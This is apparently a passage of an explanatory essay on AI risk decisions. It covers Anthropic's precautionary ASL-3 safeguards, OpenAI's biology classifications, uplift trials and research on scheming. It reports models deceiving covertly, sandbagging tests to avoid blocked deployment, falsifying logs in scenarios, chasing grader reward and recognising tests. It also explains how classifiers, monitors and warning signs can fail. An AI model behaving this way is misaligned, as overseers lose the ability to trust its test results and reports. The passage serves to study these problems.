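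A developer that wants protection under every rule has options beyond a filter, but they cost more. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests combining filters with licences or with retraining for future versions. Retraining without the disputed works would remove any copy of them, along with whatever they had contributed to the model. A sufficiently broad licence would protect the developer in every cell of the table, because the owner would have agreed to the copying, but the developer may be paying for permission it doesn't need.

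The size of that drawback depends on who is selling. GEMA represents many songwriters, so a music company can get permission for a large catalogue through one negotiation. According to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*, the prospect of more lawsuits may push Suno towards further deals. Books are harder to license. Alsup accepted that training one model takes hundreds of thousands of books, or millions if the developer uses nothing else, and no single organisation can license them all. Anthropic had argued that negotiating so many licences would cost more than the books were worth to it.

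## Extra safeguards for a model whose dangers could not be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was such a model.

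### Why doubt was enough

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, links capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Anthropic model before Opus 4 had run under ASL-2. The version of the policy in force when Opus 4 launched allowed ASL-2 only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model close to a threshold needed ASL-3, even if nobody had shown that it had crossed it. Anthropic called its decision to use ASL-3 for Opus 4 proactive, but under that rule it had little choice once it could no longer show that the model was far enough away.

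The tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared.

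Anthropic also asked experts to probe the model. They saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, according to Anthropic's findings as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. But Opus 4 made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", and on short computational biology tasks it did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier.

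The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 mattered most, because Anthropic had judged that model far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 protections were enough. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not reuse the argument that had cleared Sonnet 3.7, even though these results did not show that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 4's help.

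Anthropic had partly made this decision before it had these results. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not it had found that necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before a model needed them and to start correcting their faults. That reason holds even if Opus 4 was harmless.

Applying ASL-3 as a precaution meant that Anthropic did not have to settle whether the model needed it. But it still had to rule out that the model needed the stricter ASL-4, because ASL-3 would not have been enough in that case. Anthropic said it had ruled this out.

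### What the safeguards did and what they cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that read what users type and what Claude writes and block a narrow class of information. At first they dealt only with biological weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would mostly help with long projects that need many exchanges. The classifiers are therefore meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably enough to extract long chains of information, rather than to block single facts such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It aimed to fix reported jailbreaks within days or weeks.

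More than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without the classifiers. Employees need a second person's approval to access the parameters. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to copy, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. The controls are meant to defend against criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not against states that target the company specifically.

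If Opus 4 was harmless, the safeguards burdened users and Anthropic for no benefit. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and they add what Anthropic called a moderate amount of computing. Vetted organisations can get exemptions, but only if they already have a relationship with the company, so a student or a small laboratory is less likely to get a wrong refusal lifted.

Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, but it announced no date for deciding. A good reason to begin with the stricter safeguards is that a company can later switch off a classifier that proves unnecessary, but it can't recover stolen parameters.

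We can put the trade-off in the terms of the earlier release example, where a dangerous model turned a gain of 100 into a loss of 900, a harm of 1,000 units. Suppose the safeguards cost 2 units and prevent a share *s* of that harm, and let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected values are:

- release without the safeguards: 100 − 1000*p*
- release with them: 98 − 1000*p*(1 − *s*)
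- withholding: 0

If the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, they are worth having whenever *p* is above about 0.22%, so the dispute about Opus 4's abilities hardly affects whether to add them. Whether to release the model at all depends much more on how well the safeguards work. If *p* is 20%, releasing the model with safeguards is better than withholding it only if they prevent more than 51% of the harm. Anthropic conceded that the first version of its safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect", and testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had remedies.

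### OpenAI's decision two months later

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code to carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help, and said it chose the classification as a precaution.

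Anthropic's reasoning rested on a marked improvement over its previous model. OpenAI had seen only a small improvement, but over models that were already close to the threshold, and it argued that several small steps could together take a model past it. This argument is a good answer to a developer who clears each new model because it is only slightly more capable than the last.

OpenAI's tests were also mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts who used the agent reported that some of its mistakes could set a fairly experienced person back by months. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

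OpenAI tested one of its monitors, a model that checks biology conversations for dangerous content, on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, but about 35% of the examples it flagged were harmless. Error rates in ordinary use would be different, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen to catch more dangerous exchanges even though this meant blocking some safe ones. Fortune (2025) quotes someone at OpenAI who defended the decision and thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such measures.

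OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification in the same words. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own High-level security standard, and for a standard so vague that outsiders could hardly check. Two companies that announce extra safeguards may therefore mean quite different things.

### Can a company redefine the standard as it meets it?

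Anthropic promised in its first policy, published in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out on the day of the launch that the company had reached ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. The policy by then described the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can drop it without public scrutiny.

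Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that its board must approve any changes in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company to account. The company had dropped the promise openly, though not prominently, in March 2025. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that thresholds for different dangers don't fall into neat levels, so it preferred to review all of them whenever it adopted stronger safeguards.

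About a week before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had previously left out only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. The revised standard left out all insiders working for a state, and sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft by one of its few employees with the necessary access.

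That is a reasonable argument about novices. The timing is still a problem, because a company that can't yet meet a standard has a motive to narrow it even when the argument for doing so is sound. The precaution is easier to assess by which attackers the safeguards would stop than by its label. By that measure, the classifiers and access controls were a real addition to what Anthropic had before, but "ASL-3" required less at launch than it had two weeks earlier.

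### A trial with real novices

Most of the evidence behind both companies' decisions came from written tests and expert opinion. Three weeks after Anthropic's launch, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests measure an amateur's chance of developing a weapon. A person with excellent instructions for growing cells can still kill the cells.

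Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do biology work in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time. These models included Opus 4 without safety classifiers, so the results bear directly on Anthropic's decision.

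The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

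Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a moderate one. They had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the central tasks, but so few succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

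Suppose someone thought, before the trial, that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. A result that was not significant would occur about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. The trial took 153 people eight weeks, but hearing only that its result was not significant should lower this person's probability of a doubling just slightly, from 50% to about 40%.

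The trial also left out some of what the threshold covers, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Most had only brief training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. There is also no agreement on how much help counts as significant, so two experts could accept the figure of 1.4 and still disagree about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

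The trial makes it more likely that the safeguards Anthropic chose for Opus 4 in May 2025 were unnecessary. It does not make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out the danger, and nine months later the largest trial of its kind still could not rule it out. If Anthropic had waited for the results, Opus 4 would have been out of date before anyone could use it, since the company was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6 the month they came out.

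### Reasoning or leaked answers

A model can also do well on a written test because it has seen the answers, either in its training data or by looking them up during the test. Researchers call such a test contaminated, and its score overstates what the model can work out for itself.

One example in OpenAI's system card is a test of correcting serious errors introduced into published laboratory protocols. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for a version of o3 that could browse the web, one point above the median for scientists with doctorates. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination, that score fell, and no model in the new comparison reached the scientists' median. The change could have reversed a reader's conclusion about whether o3 matched a typical expert at the task.

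A correct protocol is equally dangerous whether the model reasoned it out or found it in an obscure paper. SecureBio considered ChatGPT Agent's ability to gather information from many sources one of its most useful abilities for a malicious user. For decisions about safeguards, the origin of an answer matters only if the user could easily have found it without the model, which is why Hong and colleagues gave their comparison group internet access.

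A model that has already seen a test's answers may score well on that test but fail on new problems, and a laboratory that trusted the score could waste months on bad advice. The best check is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI used questions that it had written with a partner and never released.

The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are an even better check, because no answers existed to leak. In October, for example, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof. Results like this show that models do more than recall, but they don't show that any particular test score is free of contamination.

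A company whose model has a disputed score can use the courts' method and assume whatever is less favourable to its plan. If it wants to release the model with weaker safeguards, it should assume a high score reflects real ability. If it wants to give the model work that people can't easily check, it should assume the score reflects leaked answers until the model does well on new problems.

### Later models and the current wording

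Anthropic's later models have made a return to ASL-2 much less likely. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model had "likely crossed" the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also treats that model as having reached it. This supports Anthropic's other reason for acting early, which was to have working safeguards by the time a model needed them, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold in 2025.

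The doubt is now about a higher threshold, for models that could replace the few specialists able to develop new weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below it. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR noted that this assessment depended on evaluations that needed a lot of human work. In November 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

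Anthropic has changed the wording of its policy since 2025. In the current version, from July 2026, it promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections for models that can help with known weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, this commitment holds regardless of what competitors do. For other dangers, the company now mostly relies on reports in which it argues for its view of how large the risk is and says whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. In its recommendations on misaligned AI, it says that a developer's case for safety can start out simple and should become more thorough "as risk becomes harder to rule out".

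The 2025 rule required the next set of safeguards if a company could not rule out a danger, while the 2026 policy treats that uncertainty as a reason to argue more carefully. This avoids imposing burdensome safeguards whenever a test is inconclusive, but leaves more to the judgment of a company that wants to release the model.

### A threshold that counts expectations

The 2026 policy's threshold for automated research is partly about AI speeding up AI development, which could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. A company that waited for proof of such a speed-up might have little time left to respond.

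Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so if a normal year's progress were equivalent to training with 9 times as much computing, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to training with 81 times as much.

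Anthropic (2026) had already said in February that "confidently ruling out" a crossing of an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which was useful whether or not that judgment was right, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

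Outside reviewers were less satisfied with the company's other assessments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. In August, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that a private version of the same report said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

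In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. It is also unclear how far it applies to messier work without clear right answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up.

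On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

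The words "or expect" made it unnecessary to settle whether the speed-up was 1.97 or slightly more than 2. METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year, so even someone who thought it was a little below 2 could expect it to pass 2 soon. Someone who preferred the 1.4 figure would have more reason to object.

If the expectation turns out to be wrong, the added burden is moderate. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed records of its internal AI development and outside review of its risk reports, most of which would be useful anyway. It does not by itself require a pause, since the company promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

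A weakness of a threshold based on expectations is that when it applies depends on the company's own forecast. Outsiders can't easily test that forecast, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about the risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

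## Deploying a model that may or may not scheme

The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 protect against people who would misuse the model, but offer little protection against a model that pursues its own aims. OpenAI and Apollo Research have run experiments to look for signs of such aims, though sceptics doubt that experiments of this kind have shown scheming.

### Training a model not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of whether training can stop a model from scheming. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described it the following month in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025). The researchers measured what they called covert actions, in which a model lies or strategically leaves out something important during a task of about five to ten steps. They chose this simpler measure because current models did not pursue coherent aims from one situation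 to the next.

The researchers started with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and wrote a short set of principles, such as not deceiving anyone. They collected examples in which the model reasoned from the principles and acted honestly, then trained it to reason and act the same way without being shown the principles. Next, they rewarded it for honest actions in similar tasks. In these tasks, the model could do what was asked only by secretly breaking a rule, so it was supposed to refuse. They also included nearly identical tasks that had an honest solution, because otherwise the model could have learned to refuse everything.

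They then tested the models in 26 other settings, which covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and several other kinds of deception. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Researchers read the model's reasoning in every suspected case and counted only the unambiguous ones. Hobbhahn thought a looser count might double the figures.

The models could have improved this much by becoming more honest, or by getting better at noticing when someone was testing their honesty. After the training, they wrote more often that they were probably in an alignment test, in about 5% of cases. The researchers checked whether this mattered by editing the models' reasoning. Removing the suspicion of a test raised covert actions from 13% to 24%, and inserting it where it was missing lowered them from 24% to 18%. Suspicion therefore caused some of the good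 behaviour, though probably not most of the improvement.

Two further experiments were more encouraging. In one, the researchers gave o4-mini a secret goal of sabotaging GPT-5 and then applied the same training. The model attempted sabotage less often, and when it did, it tended to do so openly, sometimes emailing people to tell them. In the other, they took a model that had been through the anti-scheming training and trained it further on coding, using more than 100 times as much computing. Its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. Hobbhahn still called the study a small step, because the researchers had not told the models to resist the training, and a real schemer might resist it.

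### Models that seek a high score

A model that deceives people in a test may be doing whatever it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its work, to reward, rather than following a secret plan. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a second study by Apollo and OpenAI.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behavior, because a model that follows its developers' wishes acts the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they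 could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it, for an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version mostly followed the grader, and often wrote this in its reasoning. The researchers found a weaker version of the same trend when the two sides disagreed only about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They had first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time on short coding tasks.

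The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. They also don't show why a model follows the grader. A model might treat a high score as an end in itself, or seek one to avoid retraining that would change some other aim. Only the second would be scheming, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish the two motives.

A score-seeker with no long-term aim could still do harm. It might submit work that only looks right, particularly where nobody can check it, and its behaviour is hard to predict when it believes nobody is grading it. But it has no reason to wait years for an opportunity. The earlier release table would need a third column for such a model, and a company that considered only "schemes" and "does not scheme" could easily misclassify it.

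### What the sceptics dispute

Summerfield and colleagues published their critique in July 2025, before either study. They compared research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts lost their funding after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

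Critics complained that research on scheming relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described its results in loaded language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely tells him it is blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. In another study, models underperformed on tests after researchers told them to, as an obedient model would also do.

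Summerfield and colleagues also think that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then says another is better, nobody is alarmed when the model wavers between them. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down has much the same problem, but researchers may report that it resists shutdown.

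The two studies by Apollo and OpenAI address part of this criticism. Both report rates instead of selected examples, and the later one compares copies of a model that differ only in what they learned about the grader and its rival. The complaint that the scenarios are artificial still applies. In a 2026 update on misbehaviour by AI agents, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models that covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud, but again in simulations. Such cases show that a model can behave this way, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

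Decision theory treats how bad an outcome would be separately from how likely it is. This supports Summerfield and colleagues, who reject some researchers' willingness to accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. A company can consider scheming improbable and still take precautions because the possible loss is large, so it doesn't have to exaggerate the evidence to justify them.

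The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Hobbhahn and the sceptics agree that models sometimes deceive people in tests, that a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acted, and that later models might scheme. Neither side claimed that the models of 2025 had lasting secret plans. Both sides wanted experiments that systematically vary the conditions to find out what causes the behaviour.

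### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

The economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out what someone should do if the question stays open. In *Friend or Foe*, they imagine a designer who has to decide which patients to treat. A treated patient counts as +1 if they benefit and −1 if they are harmed, and an untreated patient counts as 0. The designer knows the proportion *p* of patients who would benefit, but not who they are.

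An AI can examine further data about each patient. It is either aligned, and tries to maximize the total, or misaligned, and tries to minimize it. The designer can't tell which, but can limit the damage in two ways. One is to fix the proportion *r* of patients to be treated and let the AI choose them. The other is to limit how informative the data are, in particular by setting a floor *t* on the chance of benefiting that any patient's data can imply.

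The designer scores each plan by its worst and best results:

score = *η* × (worst result) + (1 − *η*) × (best result).

In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the data happen to suit its purpose, while in the best case, the AI is aligned and the data are favourable. The weight *η* measures the designer's caution, not the probability that the AI is misaligned.

Suppose that *p* is below one half, so the designer would treat nobody without the AI's help. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the designer should then allow data that identify patients who are certain to benefit, and restrict only data that identify those likely to be harmed. If everyone else has a chance of exactly *t*, the proportion certain to benefit is

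*r* = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

The designer has the AI treat this proportion. An aligned AI picks the patients who are certain to benefit, for a result of *r*. A misaligned AI picks the same number of patients with the lowest chance, *t*. Each of them contributes *t* − (1 − *t*) = 2*t* − 1 on average, so the result is *r*(2*t* − 1). Putting both results into the score gives

score = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*) − 2*η*(*p* − *t*).

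Raising the floor makes a misaligned AI less harmful and an aligned one less useful. Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives the best compromise:

*t* = 1 − √((1 − *p*) / 2*η*).

If this value is negative, the designer should not restrict the data. If it is *p* or higher, the designer should ignore the AI.

With 900 patients, of whom 400 would benefit, and a fairly cautious designer (*η* = 5/8), *p* is 4/9 and the formula gives a floor of 1/3. The table shows the net number of patients helped.

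| Plan | Treated | AI aligned | AI misaligned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it unrestricted data | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| Set a floor of 1/3 | 150 | 150 | −50 | 25 |

With unrestricted data, the number of patients gained if the AI is aligned equals the number lost if it is misaligned. Treating fewer people doesn't improve that ratio, but restricting the data raises it to three to one. With unrestricted data, this designer should use the AI only if *η* is below 0.5. The best restriction raises that limit to 0.9. The limit is lower for groups in which the right default is more obvious. For example, it is about 0.56 if only one patient in ten would benefit.

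Setting a floor does not dominate ignoring the AI, because it is worse by 50 patients if the AI is misaligned. Any plan that relies on the AI loses something in that case. Delegation is justified on both sides of the dispute only if the designer can accept that loss, and a loss of 50 patients is much easier to accept than a loss of 400.

The weakest assumption is that the designer knows how informative the data are. A capable AI might infer a patient's prognosis from records that look harmless. If the floor failed completely, a misaligned AI could choose 150 patients who would all be harmed, and the score would drop from 25 to −37.5. The model also assumes that the AI is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to later work, so their result does not cover a score-seeker, which would help or harm depending on what the grader rewarded.

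### Claims that depend on good intentions

AI developers can't calculate the worst case so neatly, and instead publish arguments that the risk is acceptable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made Anthropic's first such argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluding that the risk of a catastrophe to which a misaligned model substantially contributed was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6.

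Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 includes two claims about what the model is disposed to do. The first is that earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous aims. The second is that an assessment of the model found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. If Opus 4.6 was scheming, the expectation was wrong and the assessment missed something.

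Anthropic also claims that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine the assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This claim could be true even of a schemer. It also supports the claim about the assessment, because a clean result is much better evidence if a schemer could not have faked it. Much of the strength of Anthropic's argument therefore comes from a claim about what the model could not do, not just from a presumption of good intentions.

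METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence that the model does not misbehave often, but weaker evidence that it is not waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model.

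Developers can also restrict a model as if it were untrustworthy. A safety argument based on those restrictions does not depend on the model being well-meaning.

### "It could not do serious harm even if it wanted to"

A developer making the argument from incapacity uses the courts' method of assuming a disputed point against oneself. The developer assumes that its model schemes and argues that the model would still be too limited to cause a catastrophe. If this is true, the release is acceptable whether the model schemes, seeks high scores or is aligned.

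But the argument that a model is too incapable to cause a catastrophe will stop holding as models improve. Suppose a model can reliably do work that takes a person a day, and a catastrophe would require eight days' work, which is three doublings away. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that pace, the gap would close in 21 months, and at twice that pace, in less than 11. A developer that relies on this argument should say in advance what level of ability would end it, because the developer will have customers and revenue to protect by the time the model's successors reach that level.

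Anthropic's own reports show that it is getting harder to argue that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treated keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people can't read as abilities to assess in their own right. The company's August report still made the argument, but according to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), the company also expressed greater concern about misalignment and disclosed recent internal security incidents.

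The argument also depends on tests of ability, which are less reliable for a model that schemes. A compliant model asked to do its best will usually try, so its failures are informative. A schemer might fail on purpose, so failure proves less than success, as with attempts to extract a novel. The tests are therefore most reliable when the model is not scheming, which is when the developer least needs them.

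OpenAI reported some deliberate failure in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, its March 2026 study of models that reason about how someone might be grading or monitoring them. In one scenario, o3 learned that a high score on a test would block its deployment. The share of runs in which it deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved rose from 1.7% late in its capability training to 10.8% in the released model. The rate is low, and the scenario gave o3 an unusually clear reason to fail. A developer can get better evidence from work that the model has every incentive to do well, including the tasks it was rewarded for in training.

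### Recognising a test

OpenAI also tracked how often o3 recognised alignment tests during part of its capability training. The share in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, which gives some support to a developer who argues that a model is safe because of what it cannot do. But broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased in both kinds of test, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

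Later models made the problem worse. Hobbhahn reported that, by a strict count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 54% of cases that its alignment or honesty was being tested. Hobbhahn said the model's test results could no longer be trusted. Such a model may be equally honest when it suspects nothing, but its test results can't show this. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.01%, so a model may act on quite different beliefs in use than in tests.

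Recognising a test is not itself evidence of scheming. An honest model might remark that a scenario looks artificial, and a score-seeker could use the information to score higher. OpenAI considers such reasoning broadly useful for earning reward, so it expects that heavy training may produce it in many models. Honest models, score-seekers and schemers therefore remain hard to tell apart even when their reasoning is visible.

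### Training on the warning sign

A developer that finds a warning sign will be tempted to train the model until the sign disappears. In an OpenAI scenario where the model could falsify logs to avoid a penalty, o3's rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% at release, and its rate of reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says o3 may have learned to act well for good reasons, or not to write such reasoning down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

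Retraining may change whether the model schemes, so it breaks act-state independence, as deterrence did in Jeffrey's disarmament example. It may also change what a clean test result means, and that effect can be more important. Suppose 20 of 100 models scheme. A warning sign appears in 12 of the schemers and 4 of the others, so a company that holds back every model with the sign releases 84 models, including 8 schemers.

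Now suppose the company first trains all 100 models against the sign. The training makes half of the 20 schemers honest, but it also removes the sign from the other half. The company sees no warnings and releases all 100 models, including 10 schemers. That is more schemers than it would have released without the training. For the company to release fewer, the training would have to make more than 12 of the 20 honest. The company can't check this by looking for the sign, because the sign also disappears from models that still scheme.

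The researchers in the September 2025 study reduced this danger by testing the models in settings unlike those in training. They also ignored the models' written reasoning when giving rewards, although they had selected for good reasoning earlier. Commercial developers are not always so careful. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

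Even a careful developer can make its warning signs useless as evidence by training the model on them. OpenAI points out that when people catch a model misbehaving in use, developers turn the incident into a new test and then try to improve the model's score on it. That may well fix the behaviour, but the developer should keep some other warning signs out of training so that it has an independent way to check whether it did.

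## What opposed forecasters agreed governments should do

How much harm a scheming model could do depends on how capable AI becomes and how much power people give it. In April 2025, two widely read essays gave very different forecasts. The forecasters later found they agreed on many of the policies governments should adopt.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

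The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the other essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow because habits, organisations and laws have to change first. They say AI can't remove those obstacles by improving its own design, so they expect gradual effects even if models keep improving quickly.

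In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it late that year as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with five points about the future and six about policy.

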